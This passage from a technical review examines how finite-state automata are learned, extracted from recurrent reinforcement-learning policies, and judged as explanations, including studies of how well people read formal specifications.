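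*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed et al., 2025) uses a foundation model to write the entire specification. GPT-4o is given a written description of the task and a picture of the environment, and produces a reward machine, Python code for the labelling functions, and an English instruction for each machine state. The agent's network takes a numerical encoding of the current instruction as input, and the agent receives a reward from the machine for completing each stage. In three long tasks with keys, doors and obstacles, an agent with such a machine achieved nearly perfect reward, while the baselines made no progress. In a three-dimensional world based on Minecraft, the agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. These results are averages over three runs.

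ARM-FM needs somebody to describe the task first, rather than inferring it from experience. A language model then writes the machine and the labelling functions that an expert would otherwise write, so the method's value depends on whether they are correct. A second model comments on each draft over several rounds, and a person may approve or correct the result. In a larger test, Creus Castanver and colleagues had open models of various sizes write machines, code and instructions for 1,000 tasks, and another language model, from the Qwen family, scored the results for correctness. Larger models produced syntactically correct machines much more reliably.

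A machine with correct syntax can still describe the wrong task, and a judge from one of the model families under test may miss the same errors those models make. Training is a stronger check, because an agent that follows a badly wrong machine is unlikely to earn the environment's own reward. But training can miss errors that the agent's usual route never exposes, such as a labelling function that detects the blue key but not the red one. Since these environments report success and failure, one could also test each generated machine directly by running it on recorded episodes and counting how often its final state disagrees with the outcome, much as Prob-IRM does after every episode.

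## Extracting a finite-state machine from a trained network

The automata in the previous sections help an agent while it learns. Extraction starts with a trained policy, usually a recurrent neural network, and looks for a finite-state machine that chooses the same actions from the same observations. The network's memory is its hidden state, a vector of numbers that it updates with every observation. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning, and extraction tries to replace the vector with a small set of discrete states.

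The resulting machine describes the policy's memory, and it may contain nothing about the reward. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one extracted machine has a single state with a single action, "up". It is an accurate record of what that network does, but it says nothing about cars or points. (Working back from optimal behaviour to a reward machine is a separate problem.)

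### Rounding a network's memory

The Freeway machine comes from Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They run a trained network in its environment and record two vectors at every step: the hidden state, and the features that the network computes from the current observation. For each of the two they train an autoencoder, in which an encoder $E$ compresses a vector $x$ into a short code and a decoder $D$ reconstructs the vector from the code. In between, a rounding step turns every entry of the code into −1, 0 or 1:

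$$b(x)=D(\text{quantize}(E(x))).$$

They call this a quantized bottleneck network. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the encoder from learning, so they compute gradients as if the rounding step were absent. They also replace the usual activation function, $\tanh$, with

$$\phi(x)=1.5\tanh(x)+0.5\tanh(-3x).$$

Its slope at 0 is $1.5-0.5\times3=0$, and this flat stretch makes it easier for entries to settle at 0. This middle value is hard to learn with $\tanh$, which is steepest at 0.

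Both bottlenecks then go into the policy, one between the features and the recurrent unit and the other on the loop that carries the hidden state to the next step. If the reconstruction were perfect, the policy would behave exactly as before, but all the information in its memory would pass through a code with finitely many values. In practice, the reconstruction has errors. Where these lower the score, Koul and colleagues fine-tune the modified network to reproduce the original's action probabilities, which was more stable than training it only to pick the same action.

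Koul and colleagues extract a machine by running the modified network and treating each distinct hidden code as a state and each distinct feature code as an observation symbol. They record in a table which state followed each pair of state and symbol. A hidden code with 64 three-valued entries allows $3^{64}\approx3.4\times10^{30}$ states, but a network playing Pong visited only about 380. They then merge states with a standard minimisation algorithm, and also merge observation symbols that have the same effect.

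The result is a Moore machine, in which each state has one output, here an action. Even a policy that reacts only to the current image therefore needs one state for every action it uses, so the number of states can be larger than the policy's use of memory would require.

### Machine sizes and scores

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. In their Mode Counter environments, the agent has to choose the action that matches a hidden mode at every step. One version needs no memory, one gives no useful observations and requires counting, and one requires both observations and memory. In eleven of twelve settings, the extracted machine was the smallest correct one, with four, ten and ten states for the three versions respectively. In the twelfth, the modified network was right 98% of the time, and its machine had 50 states instead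 of ten.

The same thing happened with the Tomita grammars, seven standard rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. The fifth accepts a string if it has an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four states. With a bottleneck of 16 units, the method found those four. With eight units, accuracy fell from 100% to 96%, and the minimised machine had 115 states. Koul and colleagues name the sixth grammar as the only one for which they did not recover the known machine, but their results show that they also did not recover it for the fifth with eight units. The sixth needs three states, but the original network was only 99% accurate and the machines had 11 or 12. Some of those extra states may correctly describe a network that had learned the rule imperfectly.

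For six Atari games there was no known answer. The ranges below cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes:

| Game | Score of the original network | Score with bottlenecks, after any fine-tuning | States before minimisation | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
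| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

Scores fell by about half in Breakout and by between 21% and 43% in Space Invaders, though Koul and colleagues call the scores in these two games "still relatively good". They traced the losses to rare situations that the bottlenecks reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player must press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the modified network doesn't press it, and the game times out.

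The machines suggest that the policies play in three ways. In Pong, each observation symbol leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so the policy seems to react to the current observation without using memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway have only one observation symbol, so the action depends only on the time step. The policies for the other three games use both memory and observations.

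The finding for Bowling is unusually solid. The bottleneck gave every image the same code, so the rest of the network received constant input, yet it still scored 60 without fine-tuning. This test on the network itself shows that the score didn't depend on the images. The finding for Pong is less secure because it rests on the minimised machine.

### What minimisation merges

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that they could learn little more from the minimised machines. Frames from quite different moments of a Pong game led to the same state, so it was hard to say what that state represented. Minimisation preserves the machine's actions, but not necessarily the meaning of its states.

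For example, suppose a network plays a four-step game by moving up, down, up and up again, and sees a different frame, A to D, at each step. The recorded machine is a chain of four states with no branches. Its transition table is mostly blank because each frame occurred only once, and the algorithm can fill the blanks with any transition. It can therefore merge the three "up" states, since no frame followed more than one of them. The merged state has two arrows, one to "down" on frame B and one back to itself on frame D. It now looks as if the network uses the frame to choose its next action, although the recorded actions formed a fixed sequence. It also looks as if the current frame alone determines each action, with "down" for B and "up" for the others.

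Koul and colleagues' machines for Pong had almost as many observation symbols as states before minimisation, so most entries in their transition tables must have been blank too. The machines' apparent lack of memory is therefore weak evidence that the network itself lacks memory.

Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the machine before minimisation and simplify only the way it is drawn. They replace each run of states without branches with a single arrow marked with the run's length, and merge parallel arrows between the same two states. They unroll loops that the policy always repeats a fixed number of times into the sequence, and shrink the stretches before and after actual play to one arrow each. This leaves the decision points, the states from which different observations lead to different next states.

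For each decision point, they compared two frames that led to different branches, using a method that divides the difference in the network's response among the pixels. In Pong, the policy reached one decision point once per round and then followed one of three loops. The frames were almost identical, but the ball starts in a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a different routine for each.

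To test whether such a choice matters, they remove branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and redirect the machine to the most frequent branch. If the score stays within a tolerance, the removal is permanent. They call this functional pruning. The table gives their results for the smaller of two bottleneck sizes:

| Environment | States before any merging | Decision points: original → pruned | Score: original → pruned | Decision points in the minimised machine |
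|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 608 | 5 → 0 | 60 → 60 | 5 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 19 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 → 0 | 404 → 404 | 8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 → 0 | 3,060 → 3,060 | 21 |
| Pong | 383 | 0 → 0 | 21 → 21 | 3 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 → 0 | 2,580 → 2,580 | 16 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 → 0 | 1,820 → 1,820 | 30 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 → 2 | −77.1 → −80.7 | 3 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 → 2 | 500 → 500 | 2 |
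| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 → 184 | 180.4 → 172.2 | 41 |

The Pong machine with a decision point had larger bottlenecks. The last column supports their objection more strongly than the frames do. The Boxing machine had no decision points before minimisation, but afterwards all 19 of its remaining states were decision points.

In all seven Atari games, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score, leaving a fixed sequence of actions that ignores the screen. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that such a sequence must exist in a deterministic game, as all of theirs were, but they were surprised that the networks had learned to respond to the images in ways that made no difference. However, the pruned machine is a different policy from the original network. Its score shows that the game didn't require the images, but the original network did use them and might need them if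 the game started differently.

Observations matter in the control tasks, which have random starts. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the pruned machine alternates between moving left and right. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold, a sensible way to slow the pole down. In Acrobot, which has two linked rods and a motor at the joint between them, the machine swings the rods back and forth to build momentum. The Lunar Lander machine keeps 184 decision points, too many for a short description, but distance to the ground is usually the most influential feature.

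A minimised machine is equivalent to the original only on the transitions recorded in the table. In Lunar Lander, scores fell after minimisation from 180.4 to 165 and from 204.9 to 147, probably because the game's random starts led the machines to state-observation pairs with no recorded transition.

When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to Atari, different episodes produced mostly separate sets of states. They could not tell whether the method had failed or the network had stored many routines and was selecting whichever fitted best.

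Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, dealt with a similar problem in a network that steers an underwater platform against currents that can be stronger than its thrusters. Each pattern of currents is effectively a different environment. They extended the bottleneck method to continuous controls and kept only the states that the network visited under many patterns. In about 70% of test episodes, the controller cycled between a few of these states, each of which corresponded to a thruster setting at its limit. Discarding the rare states makes the diagram readable, but in Breakout a rare state was the one that mattered. Lu and Liu write that they still cannot fully understand the network.

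### Using the network as a teacher

A trained network is a more convenient teacher for the L* algorithm than an environment, because anyone who has the network can run it on any sequence. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies L* to networks that accept or reject strings. A membership query runs the network on a string.

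To answer equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a rough one built from the network's hidden states. The rough automaton starts with a single state that covers all hidden vectors. Whenever the two automata classify a string differently, they run the network on it. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample to revise it. If the rough automaton is wrong, a classifier splits one of its states in two, and the comparison starts again.

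Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement with the network, so each state in the final automaton is needed to match the network's behaviour on some actual string. Clustering methods don't guarantee this, because a bad choice of clusters can add states unrelated to the network's behaviour. However, the two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network. For some networks the process also runs for a long time and produces automata with more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues set limits on time and size and return the latest proposed automaton when one is reached.

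They tried the method on networks that had reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data for simple languages. Some had not learned the intended language, and the method found strings outside both sets that they misclassified. The test set had missed these errors because its strings were not chosen to find them. Query-based extraction searches for disagreements between the network and the extracted machine, so it is likely to test the network better than a random sample of the same size.

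Applying L* to policies takes more work. Koul and colleagues point out that a policy outputs actions, so the learner has to produce a Moore machine. They also note that an automaton built from queries remains separate from the network, whereas bottlenecks become part of it. L* also needs a finite alphabet. For camera input, someone has to decide which images count as the same symbol before the first query.

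### When a check is possible

Weiss and colleagues could not guarantee equivalence, and in general nobody can. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) studies recurrent language models, which give every string a probability. It proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a model with ReLU units is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton.

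The proof uses a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program. As long as the program is running, the network gives a string of $n$ letters the weight $1/2^{n+1}$, the same weight that a one-state automaton gives it. The network and the automaton agree on all strings exactly when the program never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs. No algorithm can compute a distance between a network and an automaton either, because a distance of zero would mean that they were equivalent. Comparing them only on strings up to a fixed length is possible, but Marzouk shows that it is EXP-hard, so the time required grows exponentially in the worst case.

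These results are about checking a machine, and they don't rule out finding a good one. They also depend on unlimited precision, because the network in the proof stores an entire stack of symbols in the digits of one hidden number. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) notes that a trained recurrent controller with fixed finite precision is already a finite-state machine. But that machine can be far too large to read, since a network with 32 hidden units of 32 bits each has up to $2^{1024}$ states, or about $10^{308}$. Researchers mostly rely on samples to judge whether a machine small enough to read closely approximates the full one.

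### Automata for robots

*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines an automaton with a neural network to control robot arms. The system, ENAP, learns from recorded trajectories, which can come from human demonstrations or from an already trained policy, in which case the learning is a form of extraction.

ENAP first turns each camera image and set of joint positions into a vector and clusters the vectors. Each cluster becomes a symbol, so nobody has to write a labelling function. A recurrent network then summarises the history of symbols and actions in another vector. A modified version of L* treats two histories as the same state if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. It can only look up what happened after recorded sequences. It adds a new state when the next vector is unlike those of all known states, and it tests the finished machine on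 further trajectories.

The result is a probabilistic Mealy machine, in which the output depends on the input as well as the state. Each arrow stores the average of the actions recorded on it, $a_{\text{base}}$. This is too coarse for precise movements, so a second network adds a correction:

$$\hat a=a_{\text{base}}+\pi_\psi(q,o,a_{\text{base}}),$$

where $q$ is the machine's state and $o$ is the encoded observation. When ENAP learns from demonstrations, it alternates between rebuilding the machine and retraining the networks.

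Pan and colleagues measured the percentage of successful attempts. In the extraction cases, ENAP compares with the policy it started from as follows:

| Task | Source policy | ENAP |
|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Insert a peg | 86.7 | 85.6 |
| Five household steps in a fixed order | 90.6 | 96.8 |
| Five steps that depend on earlier ones | 15.9 | 28.2 |

The source policy for the last two rows is FLOWER, a model with 947 million parameters that turns images and instructions into robot movements. ENAP used 571 million parameters. From demonstrations alone, ENAP succeeded on 76.0% of stacking attempts and 63.2% of peg insertion attempts, compared with 73.6% and 53.1% for the best of the other methods. On three tasks with a real robot, it succeeded between 88% and 94% of the time, while a much larger fine-tuned model succeeded between 59% and 76% of the time. The real-robot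 percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests about 17 attempts per task.

The automata contain recognisable stages. In the automaton for assembling Lego bricks, the alignment stage has a loop, and the robot keeps adjusting until the image matches the next stage. After extracting the automata, Pan and colleagues had a GPT model name the stages from typical images.

They describe the machine as an interpretable map of the agent's decision logic. The results partly contradict this for the extracted policies, because a controller that nearly doubles FLOWER's success rate on the hardest task cannot be an accurate copy of FLOWER, even if it is a useful replacement.

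The extracted machine doesn't fully explain ENAP's own decisions either. In the Lego task, it branches at the grasping stage, depending on where the brick was. Pan and colleagues explain that the correction network implicitly chooses the branch, because its movement leads to an image that fits only one of them. The diagram therefore shows the branches, but not how the neural network chooses between them. Pan and colleagues also found that different encoders gave different automata for the same peg task, and they judge an abstraction by how well the resulting policy performs.

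### Behaviour and mechanism

With all these methods, the extracted machine can be a good controller without being a true description of the network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) says that when a recurrent network is converted into a finite-state machine, the agent acts as if it followed the machine but "is not internally behaving this way".

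A surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a trained policy, learns only from situations that the policy encountered, so it may not match the policy in new ones. This also applies to surrogates without memory states. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025), for example, uses previously collected experience to distil a deep policy into an interpretable one, such as a linear function of the state.

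Bottleneck insertion reflects the network's mechanism more closely than a separate surrogate does, because the modified network runs on the discrete codes. But each stage moves further from the original network. Inserting the bottlenecks changes the hidden vectors, and fine-tuning changes the weights. The transition table omits transitions that never occurred, and minimisation then fills these gaps arbitrarily. Comparing scores fails to reveal many of these differences, since many different policies can win at Pong by 21 points.

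Faithfulness matters less when the machine replaces the network. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents extraction as a link between learning a policy and verifying it. It fits small stochastic controllers to a recurrent policy's decisions on sampled training trajectories, either with the existing automata-learning algorithm Alergia or by training the network with an encoding of its hidden states. If an engineer verifies and deploys such a controller, the guarantee holds however badly the controller imitates the network, but it doesn't automatically apply if the network is deployed instead. *Differentiable Exact Learning* states that its equivalence proofs cover the extracted controllers and that extending them to the neural ones requires further conditions.

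The natural first test of a machine meant to explain a network is to run both on episodes not used in the extraction and compare their actions at every step. This would reveal whether the machine had merely memorised its data. If the two agree throughout 50 independent episodes, we can also be 95% confident that they disagree in fewer than about 6% of episodes of the same kind, but the test could still easily miss a rare failure like the one in Breakout.

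In a deterministic game, new episodes of the same kind may be exact repeats and add very little information, so altered episodes are more informative. For example, a machine that reacts to the ball and one that replays a fixed sequence of actions can both reproduce a winning game of Pong. If the game pauses for ten frames, the fixed sequence is ten steps out of place, while the reactive machine still responds to the ball. Whichever machine still matches the network is the better description of it. Longer episodes can be just as informative. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, some networks trained on inputs of at most five symbols gave exactly the right outputs on inputs of 500 symbols, the longest tested, while others were correct only up to six.

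An extracted machine could agree with the network on every possible input and still not describe how the network works, because different computations can produce the same outputs. Testing the mechanism requires intervening in the network, for example by replacing its hidden state halfway through an episode with a hidden state that the machine assigns to a different state, taken from another episode. If the machine describes how the network works, the network should then continue as the machine predicts from that other state. If the network continues as before or does something unrelated, its memory is organised in some other way. Bottleneck networks suit this test because the codes to swap are already part of the network.

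## Does an inferred automaton explain the policy?

An agent trained with DeepSynth consists of several neural networks and a small automaton. *DeepSynth* claims that the automaton lets a human observer "easily interpret" the agent's solution and learn something about whether that solution is optimal. By 2024, Hasanbeig and colleagues had dropped "easily" and the mention of optimality. They still write that the automaton lets an observer interpret the solution, but in their conclusions they call it a human-interpretable representation of the task. These claims are different because a policy can fail to follow a correct description of its task.

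An automaton explains a policy only if four things are true:

1. People who read the automaton understand it.
2. Its symbols mean what those readers take them to mean.
3. It describes what the task requires.
4. The policy behaves as it describes.

Milani and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how closely an explanation matches the model, and "cognitive load" to mean the mental effort a task demands of a person. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the other, as when a diagram with a single state is very easy to read but explains almost nothing.

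### The case for the automaton

An ordinary DQN doesn't show what the agent is trying to reach, whereas the arrows in DeepSynth's automaton are labelled with the possible next events. Each stage also has its own network, so if an agent keeps dying in Montezuma's Revenge, an observer can see at which stage it dies and which network to retrain.

The diagram can also show designers where their description of the task is wrong. Hasanbeig and colleagues say the agent has to climb down the middle ladder before it jumps onto the rope, but the agent found a shortcut past that ladder, which appears in the automaton as an arrow from $q_1$ straight to $q_3$. They argue that such a discovery would be hard to extract from a recurrent network, which is plausible because the network would spread it over a vector of unlabeled numbers.

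A small automaton is also easy to check. In the Coffee machine, every path into the success state includes the event $c$, so an agent cannot earn the reward without coffee. A person can confirm this from the table in a few seconds, and a program could do the same for an automaton with thousands of states.

People can also edit the automaton. Someone who knows part of a task can write that part of the automaton, and the synthesis algorithm will add the rest as the agent explores. Hasanbeig and colleagues expect that an agent given part of the automaton for Montezuma's Revenge would find the key faster, but they report no measurements. *DeepSynth* also suggests that the exploration bonus could account for objectives that people know are bad.

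Finally, DeepSynth's automaton is part of the agent. DeepSynth builds it from exploration traces and then uses it to train and run the policy. DeepSynth therefore doesn't really belong where Milani and colleagues list it, alongside the extraction methods of Koul and Danesh, among methods that convert recurrent networks into a readable form. An extracted machine may fail to match the network it came from, but DeepSynth's automaton switches between the networks by design. That design doesn't guarantee what each network does once the automaton selects it.

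### How well people read formal specifications

Neither version of the DeepSynth paper tests the automata on readers. This omission is common in related work. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claim temporal logic is interpretable. Three cited social science research to support the claim, and none tested it on anyone other than their own authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults from the general public and from formal methods research groups. Thirteen were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification that limited the blue team's plans. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTLf that can also express conditions on numbers and time intervals. Participants could answer that a specification was valid, meaning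 that every plan that met it would win, that no plan could meet it, or that some plan could meet it and still lose.

Participants judged whether a specification was valid correctly 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, although they earned money for each correct answer. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

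Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Unfamiliar symbols can't have been the whole problem either, because accuracy did not differ significantly between specifications shown as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English.

In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve accuracy by having people work through examples. Participants judged whether a specification guaranteed that an agent would reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to its opponents. In one condition they only gave a verdict, in another they also built example routes to support it, and in a third they received feedback on those routes. Overall accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between the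 conditions. The earlier experiment used a different game, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that people got better at the task.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, looked at what goes wrong when people read and write linear temporal logic. After a first round with 90 students to develop the questions, they tested three more groups, all of whom had some training in the logic:

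| Group | Wrong when translating a formula into English | Wrong when translating English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The formula "$x$ until $y$" requires $y$ to happen eventually, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 treated $y$ as optional. The formula for the Coffee task contains two "until" operators, so a reader who made this mistake would conclude that an agent could satisfy the formula by standing still forever and never touching a decoration.

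### From formulas to diagrams

Readers are unlikely to make that mistake with the Coffee automaton, because an agent that stands still stays in $u_0$, which is not the success state. In general, a reader can follow a trace through an automaton without knowing temporal operators, so errors that come from misunderstanding "until" or leaving out "always" should matter less for diagrams.

The tendency to stop at the first good example has nothing to do with notation. Someone who finds one sensible path through an automaton may still miss the path that leads to trouble, and an automaton with loops has infinitely many paths. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants matched single traces to formulas more accurately than Siu and colleagues' participants judged whole sets of plans. The comparison is rough, since Greenman and colleagues' participants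 were all trained in the logic and chose between two answers instead of three. But it suggests that questions about all possible behaviours are harder than questions about single ones, and safety questions are usually about all possible behaviours.

The decision trees are the closest of these formats to an automaton, and they did not help significantly. They are still a poor substitute for one, because they have no loops and no states that record progress. A direct study could show people one of DeepSynth's automata and ask, for example, whether the agent can earn the reward without touching grass. Without such results, it is reasonable to expect that people can follow a given sequence through these diagrams, but not that they will notice everything the diagrams allow.

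### What a name suggests

A reader may follow every arrow correctly and still misunderstand the events. Sensors can attach a label to the wrong place, as the OfficeWorld experiments with noisy labels showed, but correct labels can also mislead. In Montezuma's Revenge, the label "rope" means that the character's pixels overlap with the rope's in at least one of the last four frames. A reader will probably imagine the character climbing the rope, but brushing against it is enough. Likewise, "door" means contact with the door, which opens only if the agent already has the key.

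Familiar names can also lead people to rely on what they already know. Siu and colleagues review experiments in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z read specifications about real-world things. The participants tended to reason informally about those things instead of applying the logic. The sequence "key" then "door" looks right because people know that keys open doors, whether or not the traces support it.

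The synthesis algorithm doesn't depend on the objects' names, so a simple check would be to replace them with "obj1" and "obj2". If readers can answer questions about the order of events only when the objects have their usual names, some of their understanding comes from the names rather than the automaton.

### Six states for a three-state task

For the first Minecraft task, wood and then the craft table, DeepSynth's automaton has six states, although three are enough. Tasks 2 and 5 show the same difference. The number of extra states does not simply grow with the length of the task, since the automaton for Task 3, which has four objects, has exactly the five states required.

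Hasanbeig and colleagues explain that every label before the reward looks necessary to an agent that doesn't know the task. If the agent touches iron, wood, grass and the craft table, in that order, on its first successful walk, it can't tell from this trace that two of the four objects are irrelevant, so the automaton becomes a chain of five states.

This explanation accounts for the first walk but not for what happens later. Suppose that the agent next goes straight from the wood to the craft table and earns the same reward. This proves that iron and grass are unnecessary, but DeepSynth's algorithm doesn't use rewards to build the automaton. It has to accept both walks, and with its default setting $l=2$ the smallest automaton that does so still has five states (the table leaves out empty labels):

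| State | On iron | On wood | On grass | On craft table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go to I | go to W | – | – |
| I | – | go to W | – | – |
| W | – | – | go to G | go to Done |
| G | – | – | – | go to Done |
| Done | – | – | – | – |

The two walks have produced four routes to the end:

- iron, wood, grass, craft table;
- iron, wood, craft table;
- wood, grass, craft table;
- wood, craft table.

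The agent never took the second or third of these. Both happen to be valid ways to complete the task, but the algorithm included them only because their fragments appeared in its input.

DeepSynth's actual automaton for Task 1 is more complicated. It has eight arrows labelled with objects: two each for wood, grass and the craft table, and one each for iron and the smith table. Half of these arrows are labelled with objects the task doesn't use. A chain of six states would need only five arrows, so this automaton must contain branches or loops.

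A careful reader can still work out something about the task from such a diagram, because an event can be necessary only if every route to the end includes it. In the five-state example, all four routes include wood followed by the craft table, while iron and grass are each missing from two. But this means considering all the routes, the kind of reasoning that participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment found difficult. The method also fails if every successful walk happened to cross the grass, because grass would then be on every route.

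So, at least for Tasks 1, 2 and 5, the inferred automaton records ways the agent has moved between objects. That record includes the task's requirements but doesn't identify them.

### Which route the policy takes

Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledge that their automata may contain several ways to complete a task. They argue that this "causes no harm" because the non-optimal options "fall out" as the reward propagates back through the networks. *DeepSynth* makes the same argument.

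This is a convincing defence of the agent's performance. On one possible map, an agent with the five-state automaton needs six moves to fetch wood and reach the craft table, or eight if it also visits the grass. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shorter route is worth $0.9^5\approx0.59$ at the start and the longer one $0.9^7\approx0.48$. Once the networks have learned these values, the agent takes the shorter route. The extra states use some training time and memory, but they don't make the final behaviour worse.

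The reply weakens the case for the automaton as an explanation. The trained agent stops using the option, but the option stays in the diagram. Suppose that on another map a river blocks the direct route and the shortest detour crosses the grass. The trained agent now goes through state G. The automaton can be the same on both maps, so a reader also needs the learned values to tell which route the agent will take.

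The training curves for Task 1 illustrate the gap. The automaton has six states, one of which is the goal, so up to five could need a network. Hasanbeig and colleagues plot losses for only three "active" networks, those for $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_4$. In Task 3, where the automaton is a simple chain, every state except the goal has an active network. If "active" means the same thing in Task 1, two of the five states play no part in the learned solution, and nothing in the automaton marks them as unused.

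Three active networks are also one more than the task needs, since the agent only has to fetch the wood and then take it to the table. Either the agent passes an unnecessary object on its way, or it uses more than one route. (The other version of Task 1 in their text, which includes grass, would account for the number too.)

The diagram shows what the agent has tried. An easy way to show what it does after training is to run it without random exploration, count how often it uses each arrow, and print the counts on the diagram. Readers could then quickly see the usual route and the states the agent never enters. The counts would apply only to the starting positions and maps in those runs.

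### Setting the automaton state by hand

Counting an automaton's transitions shows which events occur and in what order, but not whether the automaton state causes the agent to pursue the next event. An agent might follow a fixed route that happens to pass the right objects in the right order, in which case the automaton would only record its progress. One can test whether the state affects the agent's behavior by changing the state by hand and leaving everything else as it is.

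The simplest version of this test uses the Coffee task. A trained agent starts in cell (4,6), between the coffee machine and the office, with the automaton set to $u_0$. It should move left for coffee. It then starts again from the same cell with the automaton set to $u_1$, although it has not had any coffee. This time it should go down to the office. The environment will not reward this visit, but the test concerns only where the agent goes. If the agent moves left both times, the policy ignores the automaton state. If it changes direction but heads for the mail room, the policy uses the state, but not in the way the diagram suggests.

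For a longer task, one would repeat this for every automaton state and many positions, and count how often the agent's first event is on an arrow that continues towards the goal. The positions need some care:

- The next objects for the different states should lie in different directions. If the office is on the way to everything, the agent will reach it first in any state.
- The agent should normally visit the position in each of the states under test. The network for a late stage may never have trained on cells near the start, and a failure there would only reveal a gap in its training.
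- In a game where a collected key disappears from the screen, the image also reveals the stage. The test should then include cases in which the image and the automaton state disagree, to find out which of the two the policy follows.

The test is most informative for agents with a single network that takes the machine state as an input, as in Prob-IRM, because such a network can learn to ignore that input. DeepSynth uses a different network for each automaton state, so changing the state will almost certainly change the behaviour somewhat. The test would still show whether each network steers the agent towards the object that the diagram suggests. For Task 1, it would also show whether the networks for the two apparently unused states produce sensible behaviour.

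Neither DeepSynth paper reports such a test. Danesh and colleagues ran loosely similar pruning experiments, but they redirected the branches of an extracted machine and did not change the network.

The Minecraft results provide some indirect evidence that the automaton state influences the agent's actions on the longer tasks. Each network receives only the agent's position, so if the agent reliably acts differently on two visits to the same cell, the automaton state must be the reason. Such repeat visits are likely on the longer tasks, and DeepSynth succeeds on those tasks. Its success does not suggest, however, that each network pursues the next object in the diagram.

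### What remains inside the networks

The automaton is most useful for explaining the order of subgoals. It shows the sequences in which the agent can reach the ladders, the rope and the key, and adding counts to the arrows would also show which sequence the agent follows most often. It doesn't explain how the agent gets from one subgoal to the next.

How much this matters depends on the environment. The Minecraft grid has 100 cells and four moves, so a map for each automaton state could show the chosen move in every cell. Hasanbeig and colleagues print an example of a learned policy for Task 3. Together, the maps and the automaton would completely describe the agent's behaviour, even though each network has about 17,000 weights.

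No such map is possible for Montezuma's Revenge, where the input is a stack of images. Each of the seven networks has about 1.7 million weights, based on the layer sizes that Hasanbeig and colleagues give. To reach the key, the agent has to jump over a skull, which is the most dangerous moment in the room. The skull is not among the labels, so the automaton does not represent this jump. If the agent jumps too early and dies, an observer can tell which network was in control but not why the agent jumped when it did.

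Answering that question requires other methods, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an action. Milani and colleagues consider these insufficient for reinforcement learning because the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective. The automaton does make the problem smaller by dividing it into stages, so an investigator can examine the network for one stage at a time. But each network is about as large as the single DQN that would otherwise play the whole game.

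## What traces can and cannot determine about a task

An automaton can explain a policy only if it describes the right task. The smallest automaton that reproduces the outcome of every trace the agent has collected may not do so, because many automata fit the same traces and the true one may not be the smallest. Yet the case for a learned automaton usually rests on its fit and its size. Anyone can check the fit by running the automaton on the traces, as long as the labels are correct. A solver can check that no smaller automaton fits, though this takes some computation. Identifiability is the question of whether the available data could distinguish the true task from the alternatives even in principle.

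### A second door to the office

Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor, with a coffee machine in cell 3 and an office in cell 5. The task might be to reach the office, or it might be to get coffee and then reach the office. The agent has to cross cell 3 to get to cell 5, so both tasks give a reward of 1 at the same step of every successful episode and 0 everywhere else. More episodes would not help distinguish the tasks. In general, two tasks with reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are indistinguishable in an environment if $R_1(\lambda)=R_2(\lambda)$ for every trace $\lambda$ that the environment can produce.

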